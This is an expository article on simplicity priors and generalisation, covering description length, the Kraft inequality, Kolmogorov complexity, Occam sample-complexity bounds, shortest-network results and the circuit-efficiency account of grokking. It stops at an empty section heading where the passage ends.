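# Simplicity priors and generalisation: when the shortest program that fits the data fails on new inputs

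## Programs, description length and two kinds of generalisation

A simplicity prior weights possible explanations of data so that those with shorter descriptions count for more. It makes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations, precise enough to prove theorems about. The explanations here are programs, and a program is a map from inputs to outputs, written as a string of bits. For example, a program might take an email and return "spam" or "not spam", or take a height and return the time an object needs to fall from it. A learner receives examples, each an input paired with its correct output (the label), and has to choose a program to use for inputs that were not among the examples.

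Examples alone never determine which rule to choose for new inputs. Take a rule that depends on the answers to three yes/no questions. There are eight possible inputs and therefore 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Five labelled inputs eliminate all but eight of them, and on each of the three remaining inputs four of those eight rules answer yes and four answer no. A learner with no preference among the eight can only guess. This is known in machine learning as "no free lunch". Every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, and these make for success in some circumstances and failure in others (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). Choosing the shortest program that fits is one such assumption. A program's length depends on how the rule is written down, and it is not obvious why that should have any bearing on whether the rule gives the right answer on a new input.

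### Description length and the Kraft inequality

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it in a language that the learner fixes before seeing the data. The language has to be fixed first because, as Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, anyone who has seen the data can design a code that represents the whole data set by the single digit 1. Any code chosen beforehand can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all binary sequences of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. A large saving is therefore good evidence that the data contain a regularity.

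The code must also be prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's example has three symbols, with a written as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. Someone reading a string of these codewords from left to right always knows where each symbol ends. If c were written as 01 instead, 010 could mean either ab or ca. A programming language meets the condition when every valid program has to end with a halt statement or a closing bracket.

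Prefix-free codes obey the Kraft inequality. If the codewords have lengths L1, L2, L3 and so on, then

2^(−L1) + 2^(−L2) + 2^(−L3) + … ≤ 1.

The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) matches each codeword to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that codeword. For example, the codeword 10 corresponds to the interval from 0.5 to 0.75, which has length 1/4, or 2^(−2). In general, a codeword of length L corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths.

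*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that at most 2^k predictors can have a description length of k bits or less. A limit of 10 bits therefore allows at most 1,024 candidates, however rich the language. The guarantee for short programs depends on this limit, because with so few candidates, a bad rule is unlikely to fit a long run of examples by luck.

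### From lengths to weights

Under the simplicity prior, a learner gives each program of length L a weight of about 2^(−L) before any data arrive. These weights can serve as probabilities because the numbers 2^(−L) sum to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in a report of November 1960. Gács and Vitányi (2011) reprint the passage in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. The passage gives probability 2^(−n) to a sequence of symbols whose shortest binary description has n digits.

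Suppose that exactly three programs reproduce all the training labels, and that their lengths are 10, 13 and 20 bits.

| Length | Prior weight | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 88.8% |
| 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 11.1% |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0.09% |

Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the 10-bit program has eight times the weight of the 13-bit program and 1,024 times that of the 20-bit one. If the labels contain no errors, the data affect the weights only by eliminating programs that contradict them. If the next example contradicts the 10-bit program, the 13-bit program's share of the remaining weight rises to 128/129, or 99.2%.

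Grünwald defends these weights as a strategy for small samples, one that does not depend on nature being simple. Critics have attacked them as a belief that the world is simple, and he quotes the computer scientist Geoff Webb: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Suppose the data follow an exponential curve with some noise, and the learner must choose among polynomials, none of which is the true curve. A preference for short descriptions picks a polynomial of low degree while there are few points and moves to higher degrees as they accumulate. With high probability, the chosen polynomials approach the exponential over the interval that the data cover. A learner that starts with a very high degree will fit the first few points closely but may be very wrong about the next one. Sterkenburg, who is more sceptical, notes that "simple" is relative to a description language just as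 "probable" is relative to a distribution, so the bit counts give a reader who doubts the prior no reason to trust it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general description language is a general-purpose programming language, and the length of the shortest program in it that produces a given object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program for it is little more than the sequence itself with an instruction to print it. Andrei Kolmogorov developed the measure while studying information and randomness, and his 1965 paper appeared in English as Kolmogorov (1968), *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*. Solomonoff had reached it earlier as a by-product of his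 work on prediction, and Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, but on small data sets that constant can determine which program is shortest.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Trying all programs in order of length does not work, because some of them run for ever and there is no general way to tell which. To see that no other method works either, suppose that a 5,000-bit program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string must exist, since there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The second program needs only the 5,000 bits of the first, about 20 bits to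 write the number one million, and a short loop. It would therefore be a few thousand bits long, yet print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the 5,000-bit program cannot exist, and the same argument rules out a program of any other length.

We can still put an upper bound on an object's complexity, because it is no greater than the length of any program that prints the object. In practice, people use a more restricted language instead of a general-purpose one. Grünwald suggests a language narrow enough that the shortest description is always computable, but wide enough to capture many of the regularities one cares about. Polynomials with a fixed number of bits per coefficient are such a language. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues give the number of parameters times the bits stored per parameter as one possible measure of description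 length. With a restricted language, some regular data will look random. For example, a very short program in an ordinary programming language can print the digits of π, but a learner restricted to low-degree polynomials will never find it.

One can also measure simplicity by circuit size, the number of logic gates in a loop-free network that computes a function of fixed input width. A short program can run the same loop a million times, while a circuit needs gates for every step, so a function with a short program may require a large circuit.

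### Shortest fit, two-part code and weighted vote

In the literature, "minimum description length" (MDL) refers to more than one procedure, and these can give different answers on the same data. Yang and colleagues' MDL learner returns the shortest program that reproduces every training label exactly. In the table above that is the 10-bit program, and the other two have no influence on any prediction. The learner rejects a program that gets 999 out of 1,000 labels right, however short it is.

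In most of the statistical literature MDL means something more forgiving, at its simplest a two-part code. The learner picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data D once the hypothesis is known. When H assigns probabilities to outcomes, the second term is −log₂ P(D|H), so an outcome to which H gave probability 1/2 costs one bit and an outcome to which it gave 1/8 costs three. Misfit is allowed, at a price in bits.

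Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider n data points, all but one of which lie exactly on a parabola, where each number takes d bits to write. The parabola takes 3d bits for its three coefficients and 2d for the stray point, or 5d in total. A polynomial of degree n−1 passes through every point but takes nd bits, since it has n coefficients. A straight line through two of the points also takes nd bits once the other points are encoded. When n is greater than five, the parabola therefore has the shortest two-part code of the three, with the stray point listed as an exception. A rule that requires an exact fit would exclude the parabola.

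In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) introduced this criterion into statistics to estimate both the structure of a model and its numerical parameters. Gács and Vitányi report that Rissanen traced the invention to Solomonoff's work, but Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know that work at the time and was inspired by Kolmogorov and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968.

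Solomonoff's own procedure averages the predictions of all programs that fit the data, weighting each by its prior, instead of selecting one program. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) treats the problem as continuing a long sequence of symbols. In the modern form, M(x) is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs whose output begins with the sequence x, where L is the program's length in bits, and the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

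The vote and the shortest program usually agree when one short program dominates, as in the table, where the 10-bit program holds 88.8% of the weight. They can differ when many longer programs give the same answer. Nine 13-bit programs have a combined weight of 9/8,192, compared with 8/8,192 for a single 10-bit program, so the nine outweigh it if they all agree. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin that comes up heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose the evidence makes the first value twice as likely as the second. The best single hypothesis then puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the best prediction averages over both hypotheses and gives 4/9. They also prove that for long sequences that are typical of a computable source, prediction from shortest programs is almost always as good as the full vote. This is less reassuring for a learner with only thirty examples.

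Like Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's vote cannot be computed. Sterkenburg explains why with a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor that gives probabilities for the next bit, one can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern, which Solomonoff's vote does in theory. Working systems therefore have to restrict the candidates here too.

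### In-domain and out-of-domain generalisation

A newcomer to a town takes the bus to work from Monday to Friday and notes when the buses come. After a month she concludes that a bus comes every ten minutes. The timetable has a bus every ten minutes on weekdays and every forty minutes on Sundays. Her rule and the timetable both fit all her notes, but her rule is shorter.

Her rule will work well next Tuesday, which is a new input from the same distribution as the days she learned from. Accuracy on such inputs is in-domain generalisation. She never commuted on a Sunday, and on her first one she may wait at the stop for more than half an hour. Accuracy on inputs that the training distribution does not produce is out-of-domain generalisation. The timetable is the intended rule, the one that gives the right answer on every input of interest, in-domain or out-of-domain. For a program that does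 arithmetic or processes text, out-of-domain inputs are often just longer than any in training.

The guarantee for short programs applies only to weekdays. Yang and colleagues make the general point that two predictors can both fit the training data and receive comparable guarantees while disagreeing elsewhere, and that the bound does not measure this disagreement. Another year of commuting would not help the newcomer either, since the two rules agree on every working day.

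## Why a short program that fits enough data usually predicts well

A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 90% chance of fitting one random example, but the chance that it fits 100 independent examples is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Fitting all 100 is therefore strong evidence for a program that the learner chose in advance. It is weaker evidence if the learner found the program by searching through candidates after seeing the data, because among enough bad programs some will fit by luck. But there are at most 1,024 programs of 10 bits or fewer, and even if every one were wrong on 10% of inputs, the chance that any of them fits all 100 examples would be at most 1,024 × 0.9^100, or 2.7%. The Occam bound extends this calculation to programs of all lengths at once.

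### The proof

Let p be a program's error rate, the probability that it gives the wrong answer on an input from the training distribution. The program fits all of n independent examples with probability (1−p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn).

The learner first chooses δ, the risk of being misled that it will accept, say 0.05. It then divides this risk among all programs in proportion to their weights under the simplicity prior, so that a program of length L gets a share of δ × 2^(−L). Call a program of length L bad if its error rate is greater than

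(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Putting this value for p in e^(−pn) gives δ × 2^(−L). So each bad program fits all n examples with probability at most its share of the risk.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. This is called the union bound. The chance that any bad program fits is therefore at most the sum of all the shares, and by the Kraft inequality that sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, every program that fits all n examples satisfies

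error ≤ (length × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If a target program produced the labels, the shortest program that fits them is no longer than the target, since the target fits too. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the learned program's length in the bound with the target's. Learning a k-bit target to an error rate of ε then takes roughly 0.7 × k/ε examples, plus a few more for confidence. Langford, in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, proves the bound for any prior over the candidates, not only those based on program length, with each candidate's share of δ proportional to its prior probability.

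### The bound in numbers

For a 1,000-bit program that fits 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, the length term is 1,000 × 0.693 = 693 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. The error rate is therefore at most 696/10,000, or about 7%. With 500 examples, the same formula gives a bound of 1.39, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

| Program length | Examples | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 500 | no information |
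| 1,000 bits | 2,000 | 35% |
| 1,000 bits | 10,000 | 7.0% |
| 900 bits | 10,000 | 6.3% |
| 100 bits | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 bits | 100,000 | 0.7% |

Almost all of the 7% comes from the length term. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million only raises the bound to 7.1%. If the learner had fixed its program before seeing the 10,000 examples, the bound would have no length term, and a perfect record would put the error rate below 0.03%. Langford derives this simpler bound in his *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005). The bound is 7% rather than 0.03% because the learner uses the same examples both to choose the program and to test it.

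When the labels are yes or no, n labels take n bits, and the bound is roughly 0.7 times the program's length in bits divided by n, so it depends on how much the program compresses the labels. A tenfold compression gives a bound of about 7%, while a program as long as the list of labels gives 69%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin. A program can always fit the data by storing every example in a table. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, count the length of such a table as one bit per example for the label plus the bits of the input. With 20-bit inputs, that is 21 bits per example, and the bound is more than 14 however many examples there are.

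The true error rate may be far below the bound. Langford writes that such bounds usually require more examples than experiments show are necessary, mainly because they allow for the worst case. He also states that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information about the problem.

### Every short program that fits

The guarantee holds for all fitting programs at once, but it does not show that the shortest is the best. Programs of similar length have similar error limits, such as 6.3% for 900 bits and 7.0% for 1,000 bits in the table. These are upper limits, so the longer program may well be the better one. It could be the target itself, with no errors, while the 900-bit program is wrong on 5% of inputs. A given program with a 5% error rate has a probability of only about 2^(−740) of fitting 10,000 examples, but there can be up to 2^900 programs of 900 bits or fewer, so the proof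 cannot rule out that one of them fits by chance.

Finding the shortest program is often infeasible, but the learner can settle for a fairly short one. The original theorem already covered this case. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987) proved in *Occam's Razor* that if a method quickly produces a "nearly minimum hypothesis" consistent with any sequence of observations, then it learns in the sense that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had defined in 1984. In Valiant's model, now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner must, for any ε and δ, reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ in a reasonable amount of computing time.

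In Kearns and Vazirani's version, the program can grow with the number of examples, as long as it grows more slowly than that number. If its length grows as the square root of the number of examples, quadrupling the examples halves the length term in the bound. If its length grows as the 0.9th power, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many examples.

One of their applications shows how a learner can do well without finding the shortest program. Suppose that each input records the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, and that the label is "yes" exactly when three of the questions have particular answers. Naming one question and its required answer takes 11 bits, so the target takes about 33. Finding the smallest set of conditions that fits is an instance of the set cover problem, for which no fast exact method is known. But there is a fast approximate method:

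1. Keep only the conditions that hold in every example labelled "yes".
2. From these, choose the condition that rules out the most examples labelled "no".
3. Repeat step 2 on the "no" examples that remain, until there are none.

The three true conditions together rule out every "no" example, so at each step at least one available condition rules out at least a third of those that remain. With 10,000 examples, the method stops after at most 23 conditions. Its rule may be about 250 bits long, more than seven times the length of the target, but the bound still puts its error rate below 2%. For a rule as short as the target, the bound would be about 0.3%.

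Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt later proved a partial converse. For many kinds of rule, if an efficient way to learn them exists, so does one that works by compression. Their model differed slightly from the earlier one, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) proves the two models equivalent.

### Scarcity or simplicity

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but argues that it does not prove Occam's razor, because the proof uses only the fact that short programs are few. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For 10,000 examples that leaves 1,229 rules, most of them with enormous numbers and therefore very long programs. Yet the chance that any of them has an error rate of 0.2% or more and still fits all the examples is about 1 in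 400,000. A learner restricted to these rules therefore gets an excellent guarantee if one of them fits.

A language designed for 1,229 rules can name each of them in 11 bits, so the rules are short in that language and the Occam bound applies to them. This supports Shalizi's point, since "short" then means only that the learner's chosen language has a short name for the rule. The proof doesn't require this language to resemble Python or to have short names for the rules that people find simple.

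Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor is about finding the truth, whereas the theorem is about predicting well, and a model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the true one. Philosophers still argue over what the theorem justifies. Daniel Herrmann described "anti-Occam" algorithms as a challenge to the view that it supports the razor itself. In a reply to him, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) observe that passages in the original papers and in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook could easily lead readers to that view.

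### What each assumption contributes

The step from (1−p) to (1−p)^n requires the examples to be independent. Suppose a data set of 10,000 weather records contains only 100 different days, each copied 100 times. A program that fits the 100 days automatically fits all the records. Using n = 10,000 would limit the error rate of a 1,000-bit program to 7%, but the correct n is 100, for which the bound gives no information. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his tutorial that no one can verify. His example is also the weather, where he considers independence reasonable for well-separated days, though not exactly true. The bound also applies only to new inputs from the training distribution, which is why the guarantee for the newcomer's bus rule covered only weekdays.

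The language must be fixed before the learner sees the data, because the Kraft inequality limits the number of short programs only within a single language. If the learner designed the language afterwards, as in Grünwald's one-digit code, a one-bit program could reproduce 10,000 labels. The formula would then put the program's error rate below 0.04%, although the learner would know nothing more about new inputs. Because different data would have led to a different language, the proof would have to sum over the programs of every language the learner might have designed.

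The guarantee for a short program that fits the data does not depend on where the labels came from, but there may be no such program if the target rule is not short. If the labels are coin tosses, which hardly ever compress, the learner will almost certainly end up with a program about as long as the data, for which the bound is useless. Langford separates the question of whether we have learned from the question of whether learning is possible on a given problem, and his bounds can answer only the first. Errors in the labels cause the same problem even when the underlying rule is short, and Sakakibara notes in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the early theorems depend strongly on perfect examples.

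### The shortest neural network

Applying the bound to neural networks requires a description length for networks and some reason to think that a short network fits the data. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, provide both for data that come from a short program. They prove that, with high probability, the shortest network that fits such data has a low error rate on new inputs from the same distribution.

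Their networks are feedforward networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), written σ(x) = max(x, 0).

The programs are written in a small Python-like language whose variables are non-negative integers. A program can assign values, add and subtract, multiply by a constant, compare two numbers, choose between two values with an "if", and run "for" loops. It multiplies two variables by adding one of them repeatedly in a loop.

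Chatterjee and Sudijono translate each program into a network statement by statement. Every variable has its own position in the list of numbers, and every simple statement becomes one or two layers. To test whether two variables are equal, for example, the network takes their difference x and computes

σ(x+1) + σ(x−1) − 2σ(x).

This equals 1 when x = 0 and 0 for every other integer. For x = 2 it is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0.

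Loops are harder, because a feedforward network cannot go back to an earlier layer. Let B be the largest value that any variable can take. The network contains B+1 copies of the layers for the loop body, which is enough for any number of repetitions the program might need. Before each copy, the network checks whether the loop should still be running. If not, it discards the result of that copy and restores the old values.

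The resulting networks can be huge. The program for recognising primes has three nested loops, and for numbers up to 100 its variables can reach 10,000, so the network contains about 10^12 copies of the innermost block. Its description is still short because the copies are identical. Chatterjee and Sudijono write a network's weights in an alphabet of ten symbols, one of which means "repeat this block k times", and define the network's description length as the smallest number of symbols that specifies it. Describing a loop then takes one copy of its body and one repeat count. For a program with L statements and V variables, the network's description length is at most a constant times L³V² log B.

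The rest of the proof is close to that of the Occam bound. The translated network fits the data, so the shortest fitting network cannot be longer. There are only so many networks of that length or less, and one that disagrees with the program on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n examples with probability at most (1−ε)^n. So with probability at least 1−δ, the shortest fitting network has an error rate of at most

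(c × L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where c is a constant whose value they do not give. If several networks tie for the shortest, the theorem covers them all.

In the main example, the learner is given n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not. A short program can do the labelling by multiplying all pairs i and j from 2 up to the input and counting how often the product equals the input, since the number is prime if the count is zero. (The printed program returns 1 for composite numbers instead, but changing its last comparison corrects this without making it longer.) The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, and its values stay below N². So even if the network's designer knows nothing about primes, the shortest network that fits the data has an average error of at most a constant times (ln N)/n.

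A low error rate means little by itself here, because primes are rare. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N. To guarantee a lower error rate, the bound must be below 1/ln N, which requires n to be much larger than (ln N)².

In practice, the guarantee depends heavily on the constants. L³V² is 11³ × 9² = 107,811. If c were 1, the bound for numbers up to a million would exceed 1 until the learner had about 3 million examples, three times as many as there are numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, the learner would need about 6 million examples to bring the bound below 1, and about 165 million to guarantee better accuracy than always answering "not prime". That is still less than 0.02% of the numbers in that range, so the bound is useful only when N is very large. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful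 count could reduce the dependence on L and V, since most of the weights in their networks are zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that the network will test for primes in any recognisable way. If every number in the sample happens to be composite, the shortest fitting network is the one that always outputs "not prime". When the training distribution contains only composites, this network makes no errors on it, but it misclassifies every prime. The translation is also for a fixed N, and Chatterjee and Sudijono state that their results do not extend to inputs longer than those in training.

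Their language leaves out "while" loops and arrays indexed by a variable, though they expect similar theorems to hold for richer languages. More seriously, they offer no method of finding the shortest network except brute-force search. Their theorem does not cover networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on the training data.

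## When there are too few examples, memorising can be shorter than the rule

A program that stores its examples in a list gets longer with every example, whereas a program that states the rule stays the same length. When there are few examples, the list can be shorter. A learner that picks the shortest program that fits the data will then memorise the examples, and its answers on new inputs will be no better than guesses.

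Addition modulo 97 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and gives their sum, less 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 50 + 60 gives 13. There are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs of inputs. Storing one of 97 numbers takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so storing one example (two inputs and an answer) takes about 19.8 bits. If the rule takes 200 bits in the learner's language, memorising is shorter for up to ten examples (198 bits), and the rule is shorter from the eleventh (218 bits). These figures leave out the code that looks up a pair in the list.

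For a pair that is not in the list, the program has to return a default, such as 0, which is right for one pair in 97. The eleventh example therefore raises the learner's accuracy on new pairs from about 1% to 100%, although there was nothing wrong with the first ten. The Occam bound does not show this jump, because for a 200-bit program it gives no information with fewer than 142 examples.

The crossover moves in proportion to the length of the rule:

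| Length of the rule | Rule is shorter from example number (inputs and answers stored) | Same, if only answers count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6 | 16 |
| 200 bits | 11 | 31 |
| 400 bits | 21 | 61 |
| 1,000 bits | 51 | 152 |
| 10,000 bits | 506 | 1,516 |

The last column uses 6.6 bits per example, for the answer alone. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, count this way when they estimate how many bits a neural network needs to memorise a data set. A program does not have to store the inputs if it happens to give the right answers on them. If the answers of different programs were like random guesses, one program in 97^n would fit n examples by luck, and we would expect to find one about 6.6n bits long. Such a program is shorter than a list, so the rule may not become the shortest program until the 31st example. Counting the look-up code that the list needs makes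 the crossover earlier. If that code takes 60 bits, the 200-bit rule is shorter than the full list from the eighth example.

### Grokking

Neural networks can go from memorising to generalising during a single training run. In 2021, Power and colleagues reported this change, which they called grokking, in networks learning small arithmetic tasks. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on other inputs. After much more training on the same examples, they became almost perfect on other inputs too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to two mechanisms inside the network, called circuits. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes the answer in a way that works for all inputs.

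Their explanation depends on the loss that training minimises, which has two parts. The first, cross-entropy, is calculated from the scores, called logits, that the network gives to each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest score, and cross-entropy falls as the correct answer's score rises above the others. The second part, weight decay, is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The square root of that sum is the weight norm. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores, but this usually takes larger weights, which increase the penalty.

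Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, relying more on the more efficient one gives the same logits with a smaller penalty on the weight norm. Gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the loss long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network memorises first, and test accuracy rises later, as the generalising circuit takes over.

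For modular addition, the generalising circuit is known in some detail, because Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the calculation from the weights of a trained network. The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the two angles. With modulus p, the score for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for a few whole numbers k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer, and for a wrong answer at least some of the terms are very likely to be well below 1. No one has a comparable description of the memorising circuit, and Varma and colleagues measure it only as whatever remains of the scores when they subtract the trigonometric part.

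They first tested the logic in a simulation with two fixed look-up tables. One table was right on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs, and each was multiplied by a strength that gradient descent could adjust. When the first table had half the norm of the second and was slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the first table had twice the norm of the second, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. The simulation shows that the proposed conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that they hold in real networks.

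### The critical data size

The generalising circuit already gets new training examples right, so it needs no additional weight when they are added. The memorising circuit has to change for almost every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the data set grows, until at some critical size the two circuits are equally efficient. This is the same crossover as the one between list and rule, measured in weight norm instead of bits. Below the critical size, the network should keep memorising however long it is trained.

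Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs, using small single-layer transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). They measured memorisation alone by training networks on random labels, which follow no rule. They measured generalisation alone by training on large data sets and keeping the networks in which the trigonometric part made up more than 95% of the logits. As the theory predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logits when trained on more examples, but generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random initial weights.

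A second, more surprising prediction was that a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a subset below the critical size, because memorising becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They took networks that were perfect on all pairs and trained them further on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On subsets of intermediate size, test accuracy fell part of the way.

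Every example in the subset was one the network had already seen, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when neural networks learn new tasks. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect where the transition occurs, since it changes the penalty for both circuits alike. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues predicted it in advance and other explanations of grokking had not.

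They also trained networks from scratch near the critical size, looking for ones that would settle at middling test accuracy. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended there, one at 83%. This is weaker support, since the theory allowed this outcome but did not require it. In some runs, middling accuracy was only temporary. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data and then reached perfect accuracy.

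The critical size varied with a network's training history. Networks that had already grokked kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds.

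### What later experiments changed

The theory relies on weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call its biggest limitation, since networks had already grokked without it. They suggested that gradient descent might have a similar effect. Later work made the difficulty more serious. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. Once such a network fits its training data, its logits keep growing. The standard formula for turning logits into probabilities adds up their exponentials, and when one is vastly larger than the rest, rounding removes the others from the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and learning stalls. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo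 113 grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm increased substantially.

Other penalties can take the place of weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with penalties that favour either weights equal to zero or weight matrices of low rank (roughly, matrices built from few independent patterns). The networks grokked in both cases. With the first penalty, the ordinary weight norm grew even as the networks generalised. Notsawo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the penalty's strength and the learning rate. These results fit a broader version of the theory, in which some pressure towards simplicity moves the network from one solution to the other, but they are evidence against weight norm as the general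 measure of simplicity.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether a network has to reach a particular weight norm before it can generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks with different activation functions grokked at nearly the same norm, and takes this as evidence for a threshold. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a similar regularity, but then held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling the weights after every training step. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but took longer when it was higher. On their fitted curve, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the delay. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, so the norm seems to control when these networks generalise, not whether they do. The effect changed in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale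 the signals passing through them and so decouple the size of the weights from the size of the outputs.

The difference in learning speed has held up better. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, using half of all pairs. They measured how long each took to generalise and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equal number of random labels. They estimated that a network can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters are enough to memorise the training labels for modulus 113. Yet networks with more capacity than they needed to memorise still generalised without delay if they were small enough. Larger networks memorise faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became as fast as generalising, though with a systematic offset.

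Researchers disagree less about whether a critical data size exists than about its value. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report in *When Data Falls Short* that networks trained on 25% of the pairs or less did not grok, and they call generalisation below that level impossible by ordinary training. But their runs lasted at most 30,000 steps. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) obtained grokking for addition modulo 113 with 20% of the pairs in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, and the network that Varma and colleagues trained on 1,532 pairs had only 12%. The 25% limit therefore reflects the length of training more than which solution is more efficient. Singh and colleagues got networks to generalise from 20% of the pairs by training them to imitate a network that had already grokked with a different modulus.

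*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a failure that the theory does not cover. Networks that had grokked without weight decay lost their ability to generalise after about ten million steps, although the training data had not changed. In ungrokking, by contrast, networks lose this ability because examples are removed.

It is also unclear how much of this applies beyond small arithmetic tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that researchers have obtained grokking on other kinds of data only by starting from much larger weights than usual. Prieto and colleagues cite work suggesting that grokking is more widespread. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, in which case there may be no sharp transition.

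### Weight norm and bits

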